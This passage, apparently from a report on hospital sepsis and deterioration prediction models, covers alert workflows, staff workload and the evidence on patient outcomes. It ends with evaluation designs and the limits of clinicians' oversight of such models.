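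*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) later counted the alerts at Michigan and three other health systems, using a threshold of 6 out of 100 and no more than one alert per patient per day. The share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from about 9% in the week before the first COVID-19 case to 23% four weeks after it. The total number of alerts per day rose 43%, from 953 three weeks before the first case to 1,363 three weeks after it, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Cancelling routine surgery had removed many healthy patients, which explains the higher percentage but not the higher total.

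The two published explanations differ. The 2021 letter, which Singh co-wrote, calls the alerts spurious and attributes them to dataset shift, since fever had become a sign of COVID-19 as well as of bacterial sepsis. Wong, Cao and colleagues, whose study Singh also worked on, did not measure accuracy and say the alerts may have been correct, because the remaining patients were sicker. Either way, the pause was reasonable, because nurses could not keep up and hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infection. Collecting enough outcome labels to settle the question would have taken weeks. Raising the threshold would also have reduced the alerts, but the hospital could not have known how many true cases it was missing.

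Neither paper reports what Michigan's nurses used during the pause. In general, staff can return to regular checks of vital signs, a simple points-based warning score or fixed sepsis criteria, and calls to a rapid response team when a nurse or relative is worried. These methods may miss cases that a good model would catch, as happened with the rule-based tool and the staff's huddles in Philadelphia. The hospital should therefore write the fallback plan before launch, keep staff practised in it, and tell every ward when the alerts stop, so that nobody takes the lack of alerts as a sign that patients are well.

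During a pause, the model can keep running silently if its data feed still works. Analysts can then see when the number of alerts returns to a manageable level and check accuracy as the labels arrive. The hospital should restart the alerts only after testing the model on patients admitted since the change and finding that it meets the same limits it had to meet at launch.

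## What should staff do when an alert fires?

Somebody has to respond to every alert, so before turning a model's alerts on, the hospital should decide who receives them, how soon that person must assess the patient, what they check, what they do next, and how they record whether they agree with the alert. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data*, a 2026 review, found that published studies deal inconsistently with who receives alerts, what score should prompt escalation and whether staff can manage the workload.

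### What a response includes

*From compute to care* (Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues, 2022) describes the response to CHARTwatch, a model that predicts death or transfer to intensive care among general medicine patients at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto. When a patient's score becomes high, the software messages phones carried by the patient's medical team and the charge nurse, who runs the shift. Nurses should then measure the patient's vital signs every four hours. Twice a day, the charge nurse also receives a list of all patients with their risk groups. The charge nurse uses it to assign the sickest patients to experienced nurses and to avoid giving one nurse several of them.

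Staff followed the rule to measure vital signs every four hours after 65% of alerts in the first months and 74% about a year later. Strict compliance was probably lower, because the team counted patients as compliant if they had at least four sets of measurements in 24 hours, when the rule calls for six.

When an alert fires at Stanford Hospital, staff are expected to discuss the patient rather than start a prescribed treatment. The patient's nurse and physician both receive an alert when the Epic Deterioration Index reaches 65 out of 100, according to *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024). They meet briefly, go through a checklist of possible causes, and consider preventive steps. *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients* reports that Stanford's physicians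 move between wards with mobile devices while its nurses mostly stay on one ward, so alerting both at once suits how they work.

The time limit for an assessment should depend on how much warning the model gives. In the Boston study of the Epic Sepsis Model, Tuttle and colleagues found that half of the correct alerts came less than two hours before sepsis began, and a quarter less than 45 minutes before. With a three-hour limit, staff who used the full time would reach most of these patients after onset. A 30-minute limit would be early enough for at least three-quarters of them. Some models give more warning. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* compared scores for general deterioration at their high-risk thresholds. The median warning was 1 hour for the Epic Deterioration Index, 11 hours for eCART (another machine learning model) and 8 hours for NEWS (a British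 points-based score that staff can calculate by hand).

Staff also need a quick way to record their judgement. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) describes how TREWS, a sepsis system developed at Johns Hopkins, lets clinicians confirm that the patient has sepsis, dismiss the alert, or pause it until they know more. Pausing matters because an early alert often comes before anyone can tell whether the patient has sepsis.

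### Who should receive the alert?

Most hospitals use one of four designs or a mixture of them. The times below are rough assumptions.

| Design | Staff time | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Pop-up for the treating clinician | Seconds to close, 15 minutes to assess the patient | Staff close it out of habit |
| Passive list or icon | Almost none until someone looks | Nobody looks in time |
| Remote nurse who screens alerts first | 5 minutes to read the chart, plus a phone call | Delay, or a wrong decision not to call |
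| Automatic call to a rapid response team | 30 minutes for each member of the team | False calls keep the team from real emergencies |

Pop-ups are the easiest alerts to install and to overuse. Amusa and colleagues describe a NEWS-based pop-up at two Duke hospitals that appeared 175,357 times in a year. Some patients triggered it more than 100 times in a day, and nurses ignored 86% of the alerts. At ten seconds each, closing all the alerts would have taken almost 500 hours.

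A passive list helps only if staff have time to work through it. Amusa and colleagues cite a readmission model whose high-risk patients appeared on a worklist for case managers. Because resources were limited, staff could help only about a quarter of the patients flagged.

#### Sepsis Watch

Duke tried a different design in November 2018, partly because its earlier alerts had worn staff out. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes the system, Sepsis Watch, which covers an emergency department with about 200 visits a day. A rapid response nurse, usually working elsewhere in the building, monitors the department's patients on a tablet. Black cards mark patients who already meet the criteria for sepsis, and red cards mark those the model rates as high risk.

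The nurse reads the patient's chart and phones the emergency physician in charge. If the physician agrees that sepsis is likely, the nurse moves the patient to a treatment list, which tracks the tests and medicines due within three and six hours. The emergency staff still order and give all treatment. The nurse phones them again if something is late.

On an average day, about 14 patients met the sepsis criteria and 7 more were at high risk, so the nurse had less than one new patient an hour to discuss. Because alerts arrive unevenly, the team also chose a threshold that would produce no more than about four high-risk alerts in any hour. Building the system took about 8,000 hours of staff time, not counting students and trainees.

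The person who screens alerts can filter out false ones but may also delay true ones. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* reports interviews with 15 of the nurses and physicians. Nurses said they often waited for more results before they felt confident enough to call, and a physician busy with a resuscitation might then be unreachable for an hour or two. Physicians found the calls harder to ignore than pop-ups, but one described them as "completely disruptive to workflow", especially when they contained nothing new. The nurses learned to discuss several patients in one call and to avoid calling during shift changes. Duke later stopped requiring a call if the physician had already ruled out sepsis or begun treatment.

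#### Calling the rapid response team automatically

A rapid response team brings intensive care skills to patients on ordinary wards, normally when a nurse or doctor calls. An automatic call provides a backup when nobody notices a patient's decline or makes the call. According to *A model-based cost-utility analysis of an automated notification system for deteriorating patients*, this is the usual reason hospitals with such teams fail to rescue a patient.

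The staff time needed to find each true case depends heavily on the number needed to evaluate (NNE), which is how many alerts staff must assess to find one true case. If two people spend 30 minutes on each visit, an NNE of 4 means four staff hours per true case, and an NNE of 25 means 25 hours. Automatic calls therefore make sense only if the threshold is very selective or someone screens the alerts first. Kaiser Permanente, an American health system, does both. Its deterioration model produces only 2.8 alerts per 100 patients a day, and specially trained nurses review them remotely, according to *Evaluation of NEWS2 response thresholds in a retrospective observational study*.

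A hospital can also have existing ward staff relay alerts to clinicians. At Goshen Health in Indiana, which uses fixed rules instead of a prediction model, nurses and doctors were often away from their screens. *Beyond the Alert* (Biesack, 2026) reports that the best recipients were the unit secretaries, who sit at a workstation all day and take each alert to a clinician in person.

### How many alerts can a ward handle?

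A hospital can estimate a ward's workload before launch. If each case the model catches produces one true alert, then

$$\text{alerts per day}=\text{new cases per day}\times\text{sensitivity}\times\text{NNE}$$

Suppose a 30-bed ward has one new case every three days, and the model has a sensitivity of 60% and an NNE of 25. The ward will receive ⅓ × 0.6 × 25, or 5 alerts a day. If each assessment takes 15 minutes, staff will spend 75 minutes a day assessing patients and find one true case every five days.

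The hospital can reduce that load in three main ways, compared here using invented figures. Raising the alert threshold lowers sensitivity to 45% and the number needed to evaluate (NNE) to 15. Silencing removes 40% of alerts, both true and false. A remote nurse who screens the alerts passes on two a day and wrongly holds back one in ten true alerts.

| | Alerts reaching the ward per day | True alerts per day | NNE | Bedside time per day |
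|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 5 | 0.20 | 25 | 75 minutes |
| Higher threshold | 2.25 | 0.15 | 15 | 34 minutes |
| Silencing repeats | 3 | 0.12 | 25 | 45 minutes |
| Remote screening | 2 | 0.18 | 11 | 30 minutes |

Having a remote nurse screen alerts looks best for ward staff, but the nurse spends another 25 minutes reading five charts, and the hospital has to cover the role day and night. The role is easier to justify if one nurse can serve ten wards.

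Silencing repeat alerts reduces their number without making them more accurate. When Wong and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence after each alert from the Epic model, the total fell substantially at all four health systems, but the positive predictive value (PPV) stayed low. In Boston, the rule also made the model worse at ranking patients. When a true alert is silenced, staff may already have assessed the patient after the first alert and kept watching. But if they dismissed the first alert, they may not get another until the patient is much sicker.

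After an alert, CHARTwatch silences further alerts for that patient for 48 hours. After that, the patient triggers another alert only if their risk has dropped below the high group and risen again. Staff therefore need the four-hourly vital signs and the charge nurse's list to notice when a patient who has stayed at high risk is getting worse. Sepsis Watch originally hid a patient for 12 hours when a nurse pressed "snooze", but its second version removed that option and kept every patient visible.

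It is better to start by choosing the threshold with the staff who will respond. Clinicians at St. Michael's said they would accept two false alerts for each true one. The developers aimed for a positive predictive value of 40%, or 1.5 false alerts for each true one, but got 27% in live use, or about 2.7. The load was still light, at 2.6 alerts a day among 84 patients. With two thresholds, a hospital could send messages only for the highest scores, as suggested for P-WIN in Philadelphia. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* (2026) proposes an amber level at a score of 50 and a red one at 80.

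### How staff respond in practice

Response rates vary widely. Henry and colleagues note that most earlier systems either reported responses to between 6% and 45% of alerts or needed dedicated staff. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, published in 2026, cites a major health system whose staff acknowledged only 13% of the Epic Sepsis Model's alerts in 2023, and attributes this to alert fatigue and workload as well as the model. Many trainee doctors still find sepsis alerts disruptive and unhelpful, according to *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees*, another 2026 study.

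TREWS did far better at five Johns Hopkins hospitals between 2018 and 2020, even though its alert is only an icon that clinicians are free to ignore. Of the 31,591 patients who triggered the alert, clinicians recorded a judgement within an hour for 53%, within three hours for 73%, and eventually for 89%. The system flagged fewer than 7% of patients, and about a quarter of those had sepsis, so staff had more reason to look than nurses with the NEWS pop-up did. But clinicians would have missed a 30-minute limit for at least 47% of flagged patients, judging by when they entered their responses in the software.

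Whether an alert received a judgement within three hours depended more on the clinician than on the patient. Emergency department clinicians were 22% more likely to record one than ward clinicians, and clinicians who had recently used the tool were 22% more likely than those who had not. Clinicians were also more likely to respond on the day shift, and less likely if their unit had received many alerts in the previous 24 hours. The last result is consistent with alert fatigue, although busy units may just have had less time.

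Clinicians' recorded judgements can be wrong, so a hospital cannot use them as outcome labels. In patients who met the study's later definition of sepsis, clinicians confirmed only 71% of the alerts they judged. They were more likely to dismiss a true alert in the evening or at night, in younger patients, and when typical symptoms were absent. About half of the 10,644 patients in whom they confirmed sepsis did not meet the later definition.

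Patients with sepsis received an antibiotic order about 1.9 hours sooner, at the median, when a clinician confirmed the TREWS alert within three hours than when nobody did. Much of that gap may arise because clinicians quickly confirm alerts for obvious cases, which they would treat quickly even without the software. Johns Hopkins and two of the researchers have a financial interest in TREWS.

Henry and colleagues' interviews with 20 physicians and nurses help to explain why clinicians used the model. The interviewees did not feel they needed to understand its calculations. They trusted it because colleagues recommended it, they had watched it work, and they could check its alerts against the patient. At their request, the developers had delayed each alert until there was a sign of organ dysfunction, which gave staff less warning but made the alerts easier to believe. At Duke, some physicians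 complained that calls came too late, after they had already ordered blood cultures. The useful period for an alert, which can be short, runs from the first sign a clinician can verify to the point when they would have acted anyway.

### When the score and the patient disagree

No trial has established the best response to a doubtful score. The steps below are based on how the models work and on the hospital workflows described earlier. Each hospital should adapt them with its own clinicians.

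#### A high score in a patient who looks well

1. Go to the bedside, take a full set of vital signs, and ask the patient and their nurse what has changed.
2. Check the values behind the score and when staff recorded them. Repeat any that look wrong. The CHARTwatch team found a body temperature of 700 °C in its training data.
3. Look for an illness that has yet to show itself, such as a new source of infection. A good appearance lowers the risk but doesn't remove it. If the PPV is 15%, and looking well is three times as common among patients without sepsis as among those with it, the patient's risk is still about 6%.
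4. Treat if the assessment supports it, but not because of the score alone. Otherwise, set a time to reassess the patient and say what would prompt an earlier review.
5. Record the disagreement and the reason, and tell the next shift.

#### A low score in a patient who looks ill

1. Act on the patient's condition. Call the physician or the rapid response team as if there were no model.
2. Do not wait for the next score. A model with 60% sensitivity misses four cases in ten, and one emergency physician told Henry and colleagues that TREWS "can't help you with what it can't see".
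3. Write down what is worrying, including signs with no field in the record, such as new confusion or a change in colour. In a study of 3,185 patients, Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019), in *The fifth vital sign?*, found that nurses' ratings of their own worry predicted deterioration within 24 hours.
4. Once the patient is safe, report the low score as a possible miss.

#### A score calculated from missing data

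1. Find out which values are missing or old. CHARTwatch fills a gap with the patient's last measurement or, if there is none, with an average. A patient whose blood nobody has tested can therefore look normal to the model.
2. Treat the risk as unknown instead of low. This applies especially to the Epic Sepsis Model in the first hour, if the patient has no blood count yet.
3. Measure the vital signs by hand, and order any missing test that the patient's condition justifies.
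4. Look at the new score when the results arrive, but do not let a lower number cancel a concern that the assessment raised.
5. If several patients have the same gap, report a possible fault immediately and return to the ward's usual checks.

For these steps to work, the screen must show how old each important input is and mark scores that depend on values filled in for missing data. Otherwise, many clinicians will accept a plausible number without checking it.

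### Getting reports to the monitoring team

Nurses need to be able to report a suspected wrong score in under a minute. TREWS has a feedback button, and Duke put a two-minute survey on the Sepsis Watch tablet. The form should capture the patient, the time and the score automatically, so the nurse adds only what seemed wrong. An analyst can then find the stored inputs for that moment and work out whether the cause was a data fault, a display fault or an ordinary model error.

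Staff need to be able to reach someone by phone at any hour to report a possible data fault, because the same fault may be affecting every ward. Two similar reports in one shift should be enough to start a check of the data feeds. Other feedback can go to a regular meeting. CHARTwatch's committee of physicians, nurses and a data scientist met weekly at first and monthly later. When staff reported that a few patients were setting off many alerts, the hospital began silencing each patient's alerts after the fifth. At Duke, feedback showed that messages sent through the nurse in charge of triage were not reliably reaching the bedside, so the Sepsis Watch nurse began phoning the patient's own nurse.

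The monitoring team should not treat the number of reports as a measure of accuracy, because staff notice a false alarm at once but may never learn that a patient who deteriorated on another ward had a low score. The team can correct for this by reviewing a small random sample of alerts each month, along with every unplanned transfer to intensive care that had no alert. It should also tell the people who reported a problem what it found. Several of Duke's emergency physicians asked for this feedback, including details of the sepsis cases they had missed and the model had flagged.

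## Do live prediction models improve patients' outcomes?

A model can correctly identify high-risk patients without improving their outcomes. *A trial of a real-time Alert for clinical deterioration in Patients hospitalized* reports a test of deterioration alerts on eight general wards of a St. Louis hospital between 2007 and 2011. Patients who triggered an alert were about five times as likely as others to need intensive care and about nine times as likely to die. But flagged patients had no better outcomes when nurses received the alert than when the software withheld it.

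An alert helps only if it arrives before staff already know about the problem, changes what they do, and leads to a treatment that works better when given sooner. Alerts often don't meet the first condition. Wong and colleagues compared the timing of correct alerts from the second Epic Sepsis Model with that of the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. The median lead over clinicians ranged from 1.4 hours at Emory to 7.1 hours at Michigan, but in Oregon a quarter of correct alerts had essentially no lead.

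A model's potential benefit shrinks at each step from detection to treatment. Suppose 30 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, three of the 30 would die without the model, and the model flags 18 of the 30. Suppose also that 12 of those alerts come before staff suspect sepsis, and 8 of the 12 lead to earlier treatment. If earlier treatment prevents a fifth of the deaths among those 8 patients, the model prevents 0.16 deaths, or about 5% of the total. Even if all 18 alerts led to earlier treatment, it would prevent only 12%. Most of the studies described here report larger reductions, so it matters how they chose their comparison groups.

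### Prompt answers against late ones

The weakest study design compares patients whose alerts staff answered quickly with patients whose alerts they answered late or not at all. The best-known result for a sepsis model comes from such a comparison. The model, Johns Hopkins' TREWS, monitored about 590,000 patients at five hospitals, and clinicians are free to ignore its alerts. In *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes*, Adams and colleagues (2022) analysed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS flagged before they started antibiotics. After adjustment for severity of illness, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours, a relative reduction of 19%.

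Clinicians' behaviour, not chance, determined each patient's group. The comparison understates the benefit if staff answer alerts sooner for the sickest patients, and overstates it if they answer sooner for textbook cases, which are easier to treat. Henry and colleagues found that clinicians dismissed more true alerts at night and in patients without typical symptoms, which suggests that the second bias is present. Night shifts also have fewer staff, which could raise mortality with or without a model. Papareddy, Jessurun Lobo and colleagues (2025), in *Transforming sepsis management*, note that the study had no group without TREWS, and that later analyses criticised it for leaving out false detections and patients already on antibiotics.

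Even with perfect adjustment, the result would measure the benefit of answering alerts promptly, not the benefit of having the system. If TREWS had led some doctors to wait for an alert before acting, prompt answers would still have looked better than late ones. Johns Hopkins and two of the researchers also stand to gain financially from TREWS.

### Before and after launch

A before-and-after study compares all patients in two periods, so staff's choices don't affect which group a patient is in. But anything else that changed between the periods can look like an effect of the model.

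At San Diego, mortality among patients with sepsis was 10.3% in the two years before COMPOSER's launch and 9.5% in the five months after it. Boussina and colleagues used a time-series model to forecast what mortality would have been without the alerts, based on earlier trends, the season, patient numbers and severity of illness. The forecast was 11.4%, so they estimate that COMPOSER cut mortality by 1.9 percentage points (0.3 to 3.5) and that 22 more patients survived.

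More than half of that effect, 1.1 points, comes from the forecast that mortality would have risen. The forecast may be right, since sepsis is deadlier in winter and the launch was in December, but its estimate of winter's effect comes from less than two years of data, all from the pandemic. A plain comparison of the two periods gives a fall of 0.8 points, with an interval of roughly −1.1 to 2.7, which is compatible with no change.

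The share of patients who received all the recommended sepsis care rose from 48% to 53%, with increases at both emergency departments. Mortality fell significantly at only one of them, the "safety net" hospital. Boussina and colleagues report no other improvement programme at the time, but the launch came with six months of preparation and staff training. They did not measure whether patients without sepsis received unnecessary antibiotics. COMPOSER's developers ran the study, and one of them, Shamim Nemati, co-founded a company to commercialise such tools.

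A larger before-and-after study, by Nahass and colleagues, appeared in *NEJM AI* in 2026. RWJBarnabas Health, a New Jersey hospital group, connected the Epic Deterioration Index to its rapid response teams, who get a message on their phones when a patient scores above 60. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* gives the results for 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals. Mortality fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, and the odds of death fell by 18% after adjustment for risk. The share of these stays with a rapid response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, while transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

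The unadjusted odds of death fell by 24%, so adjustment removed about a quarter of the effect. This suggests that the later patients were already less ill. One possible reason is that the study counted only patients with high scores. If training leads nurses to measure vital signs more often, more patients with a brief abnormality will score above 60, and mortality in this high-score group will fall even if no deaths are prevented. Counting deaths among all admissions would avoid this problem.

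The additional calls may not explain the whole effect. An 18% reduction in odds from a starting mortality of 23.1% is about 3.3 fewer deaths per 100 patients, and about 12 more stays per 100 included a call. For the additional calls alone to explain the reduction, more than one in four would have had to save a life. Some of the benefit may have come from earlier calls for patients who would have had one anyway, or from staff training. The steady number of transfers could also reflect a less ill group of patients, although Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, takes it as proof that early visits prevent needless intensive care.

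Similar improvements have followed much simpler alerts that use no machine learning. Subbe, Duller and Bellomo (2017), in *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients*, studied two ward areas of a British hospital where software began to send abnormal vital signs to the rapid response team. There were 173 deaths among 2,139 patients before the change and 147 among 2,263 after it, a relative fall of about 20% in the death rate. This was also a before-and-after study, so part of the fall may have had other causes.

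### Adding wards without alerts

A comparison group helps to separate the effect of a launch from changes that affect the whole hospital. Verma, Stukel and colleagues (2024) used one in their study of CHARTwatch, which included 13,649 admissions to general medicine at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto. Deaths among patients not receiving palliative care fell from 2.1% before launch to 1.6% after it, an adjusted relative risk of 0.74 (0.55 to 1.00). Global News (2024) and others reported this as a 26% reduction.

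Over the same years, such deaths also fell from 2.1% to 1.9% among 8,470 admissions to heart, lung and kidney wards that had no alerts. A *difference-in-differences* analysis, which subtracts the change on these comparison wards from the change on the wards with alerts, gave a relative risk of 0.79, with an interval from 0.50 to 1.24. The best estimate, about a fifth fewer deaths, would be a worthwhile benefit, but the data are compatible with anything from half as many deaths to about a quarter more. The result also depends on the assumption that both groups of wards would have followed the same trend without alerts, which is doubtful because the pandemic affected them differently.

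The choice of outcome also affects the result. If alerts prompt earlier conversations about end-of-life care, more dying patients will move to palliative care, and their deaths will not be counted. The hospital group that owns St. Michael's has a commercial interest. Its director of AI commercialisation was the guest when the emergency medicine podcast The SGEM (2024) appraised the study.

Mount Sinai's *Real-Time Machine Learning Alerts to Prevent Escalation of Care* (2024) also compared wards without randomising them. Contrary to the team's expectation, alerts sent directly to ward clinicians did not significantly reduce escalations of care, although mortality may have been lower with the alerts.

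More convincing evidence comes from Kaiser Permanente, which introduced its deterioration model at 19 hospitals, one after another, along with remote nurses who screen the alerts. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Deterioration* (Escobar et al., 2020) compared patients who reached the alert threshold after launch with similar patients at hospitals still waiting for the system. Mortality within 30 days was 16% lower (10% to 22%) with the system. Kaiser chose the order of the hospitals, so those that launched first may have been improving faster anyway.

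### Just above and just below the threshold

A *regression discontinuity* study compares patients just above and just below the alert threshold. At Stanford, a score of 65 triggers an alert and a score of 64 does not, although patients with these scores are nearly alike. If bad outcomes drop suddenly at 65, the alert is probably the cause.

Gallo and colleagues studied four medical wards with 9,938 patients, of whom 963 had scores close enough to the alert threshold for the main analysis. The alert and the bedside meeting that follows it reduced escalations by 10.4 percentage points, with a wide interval of 0.8 to 20.1. This estimate applies only to patients near the threshold, so it doesn't show whether alerts help patients with scores far from it, such as 90.

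In this study, escalations included calls to the rapid response team, transfers to intensive care and cardiac arrests. A nurse who has just met the doctor at the bedside has less need to call the team, so calls can fall even if patients are no better. At RWJBarnabas, which uses the same Epic model, the calls were the intervention, and researchers welcomed a rise in them. A count of calls alone can't show whether patients at either hospital benefited.

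### Randomised trials

Randomising patients removes most of these biases, but the trials so far are few and often small. *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts* covered 571 patients at the St. Louis hospital. The software sent alerts to the rapid response team for some patients and hid the alerts for the rest. The rates of transfer to intensive care were similar in the two groups, at 17.8% and 18.2%. The odds ratio was 0.97, with a confidence interval from about 0.64 to 1.49, so the trial could have missed a substantial effect on transfers. Mortality did not differ, but patients whose alerts reached the team had shorter stays, averaging 8.4 days compared with 9.4.

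*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* found that only 3 of 11 studies of emergency department sepsis models measured what happened after an alert. Two were the COMPOSER and TREWS studies. In the third, a randomised Thai trial, 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour of arrival when alerts were used, compared with about 60% when they were not. That is a real change in care, but the review reports better patient outcomes only for COMPOSER and TREWS, neither of which was randomised.

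#### CONCERN

The strongest evidence for a machine learning model comes from a trial of CONCERN, which predicts deterioration mainly from how nurses document their care. A worried nurse checks a patient more often and writes more notes, and the model picks up this pattern before vital signs change much. *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti et al., 2025) randomised 74 hospital units in two American health systems to show the score or continue as usual. The trial included about 61,000 admissions over a year.

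In-hospital mortality was 0.55% on units with the score and 0.95% on units without it, which NEJM Journal Watch equates to one death prevented for every 250 patients. After adjustment, the risk of death was 36% lower with the score (22% to 47%), and stays were 11% shorter.

However, unplanned transfers to intensive care were 25% more common (9% to 43%). The trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, listed these transfers among the outcomes the system was meant to reduce. Prompt transfers may be how CONCERN saved lives, in which case the rise is justified. But a hospital whose intensive care unit is already full might not get the same benefit, and could delay care for other patients. Liu, reviewing the trial for clinicians, advises increasing intensive care capacity first.

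The trial randomised only 74 units, rather than 61,000 individual patients, so chance differences in staffing or in how ill patients were could have affected the mortality result. The 36% reduction is also far more than most hospital interventions achieve, and the model's developers ran the trial. Other researchers need to repeat it before hospitals plan around a reduction that large.

### The model or everything around it?

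Most of these hospitals launched a model with training, new rules for responding to it, and sometimes extra staff. A senior author at RWJBarnabas told Rutgers Health that the benefit was "not produced by an algorithm but by the partnership around the algorithm". *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems: more than just the algorithm*, an editorial on COMPOSER, makes the same point.

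The best evidence for this view is a trial that used no machine learning. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi and colleagues, 2024) tested an alert based on three bedside signs: breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state. It was a *stepped-wedge* trial, in which every ward starts without alerts and the wards switch them on in random order. Across 45 wards in Saudi Arabia and 60,055 patients, mortality fell by 15% (7% to 23%). The TREWS, COMPOSER and Kaiser studies report similar reductions for far more complex models. The alerts also had downsides, including more *Clostridioides difficile* infections, which antibiotics can cause.

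A mediocre model can also help if staff are ready to act on its alerts. Boussina and colleagues cite a small randomised trial in an emergency department of the first Epic Sepsis Model, which performed so poorly in Michigan's tests. Patients whose alerts reached staff, including a pharmacist, spent more days alive and out of hospital over the next four weeks than patients whose alerts did not.

The two St. Louis trials come closest to isolating the alert's effect, because both groups of patients were in the same hospital and had the same rapid response service. Neither trial found fewer deaths, although the second found shorter stays. Stanford's study also compared patients on the same wards, but found a benefit only for a combined outcome that includes rapid response calls. CONCERN is the main evidence that prediction models can reduce deaths, since it gave staff information rather than a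 new response team, and mortality fell.

A well-organised response to early warnings probably saves lives, but it is much less certain that a complex model saves more lives than a simple score such as NEWS. Finding out would require using the model in one group of wards and the score in another, with the same staff, protocol and number of alerts in both, and none of the studies described here did this. A hospital with little money may therefore gain more from staffing the response than from buying a better model.

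### How a hospital can evaluate its own launch

One hospital can rarely measure an effect on deaths, so hospitals that want to study deaths should pool their data. An evaluation needs about 11,400 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2.1% to 1.6%, the fall seen at St. Michael's. The general medicine service there admits about 2,600 patients a year, so recruiting both groups would take more than eight years. About 3,200 flagged patients per group are enough to detect a fall from 10% to 8% in the share who have a cardiac arrest or are transferred to intensive care.

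**Staggered rollout.** The hospital launches the alerts on a few wards at a time, in random order, and compares wards with and without them in the same months. If deaths fall from 2.0% to 1.5% on wards with alerts and from 2.0% to 1.8% on those still waiting, the estimated effect is 0.3 points, not 0.5. Patients on one ward share the same staff, so each adds less information than a separately randomised patient would. The required sample grows by a factor of

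$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of patients per ward and $\rho$ measures how alike patients on the same ward are. With 800 patients per ward and a $\rho$ of only 0.001, the hospital needs 1.8 times as many.

Few clinicians would agree to withhold alerts for the patients with the highest scores, but a trial can randomise alerts only for patients whose scores are near the threshold. Often nobody knows whether that threshold should be, for example, 55 or 65. The software can alert staff to every patient above 65 and none below 55, and choose at random in between. This shows whether the additional alerts are worth the work, but not whether the alerts above 65 are.

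**Interrupted time series.** If the alerts must start everywhere at once, analysts can fit a line to monthly results before launch and test whether it shifts afterwards:

$$y_t=a+bt+cL_t+d\,(t-T)L_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the outcome in month $t$, $T$ is the month of launch, and $L_t$ is 0 before launch and 1 after it. The jump at launch is $c$, and the change in trend is $d$. At least a year of data on each side of the launch helps to separate the model's effect from seasonal changes, and comparison with a similar hospital without alerts makes the result more credible. A hospital that launches after an unusually bad few months will probably see an improvement with or without the model.

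With any of these designs, the hospital should count outcomes among all eligible patients, because alerts can change who receives a diagnosis of sepsis or a high score. It should also track possible harms, known as *balancing measures*:

| Balancing measure | Possible harm |
|---|---|
| Antibiotics given to patients who prove to have no infection; *C. difficile* infections | Overtreatment |
| Intensive care transfers, occupancy and refused admissions | Too few beds for other patients |
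| Staff minutes per alert; delays in answering other calls | Less attention for patients without alerts |
| Deaths from all causes, including in palliative care | An apparent benefit caused by reclassifying deaths |

Analysts also need these figures from before launch, so they should start collecting them during the silent trial. Staff time is the hardest to reconstruct later because the health record shows when a nurse closed an alert but not how long the nurse then spent at the bedside.

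## Can clinicians catch a model's mistakes?

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) notes that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union and the World Health Organization recommend that clinicians review an AI system's output before anyone acts on it. People usually call this human oversight, a term that covers two tasks. In *case-level oversight*, a clinician decides whether one alert is right for one patient. In *system-level oversight*, somebody notices that the model as a whole has gone wrong. Clinicians have a fair chance of judging a single case because they can examine the patient, but they have almost no chance of noticing from the bedside that a model is gradually getting worse.

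### A decline seen by one nurse

Suppose a model's PPV falls from 20% to 15%, as in the control chart example, and a nurse receives two alerts a shift.

| | PPV of 20% | PPV of 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts in which both alerts are false | 64% | 72% |
| Average number of true alerts in 20 shifts | 8 | 6 |
| Range that covers 95% of 20-shift periods | 3 to 13 | 2 to 11 |

The two ranges overlap almost completely. The nurse has about a one-in-three chance of seeing at least as many true alerts in 20 shifts after the fall as in 20 before it. A formal test needs about 700 alerts from each period, and a nurse who works three shifts a week would take more than two years to receive that many. The nurse would also have to learn how every alert turned out, but many patients change wards or go home before the hospital can assign an outcome label. A CUSUM chart that pools 200 alerts a week from the whole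 hospital detects the same fall in about four weeks.

A rise in missed cases is even harder to notice from the bedside, because the model sends no alert for these patients and each nurse sees few of them.

Staff can notice some faults in the model as a whole, such as an impossible input or a sudden surge in alerts. Michigan's nurses noticed such a surge in April 2020, but they couldn't tell whether the extra alerts were false.

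### Two forms of automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system. It can lead a clinician to follow wrong advice, such as giving antibiotics to a patient with a high score but no infection, or to miss what the software did not flag, such as when a clinician puts off an examination because no alert has appeared. AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, links the bias to time pressure and heavy workload, both common on hospital wards. It also describes *vigilance decrement*, in which clinicians may gradually stop checking a model that is rarely wrong and so miss its few errors.

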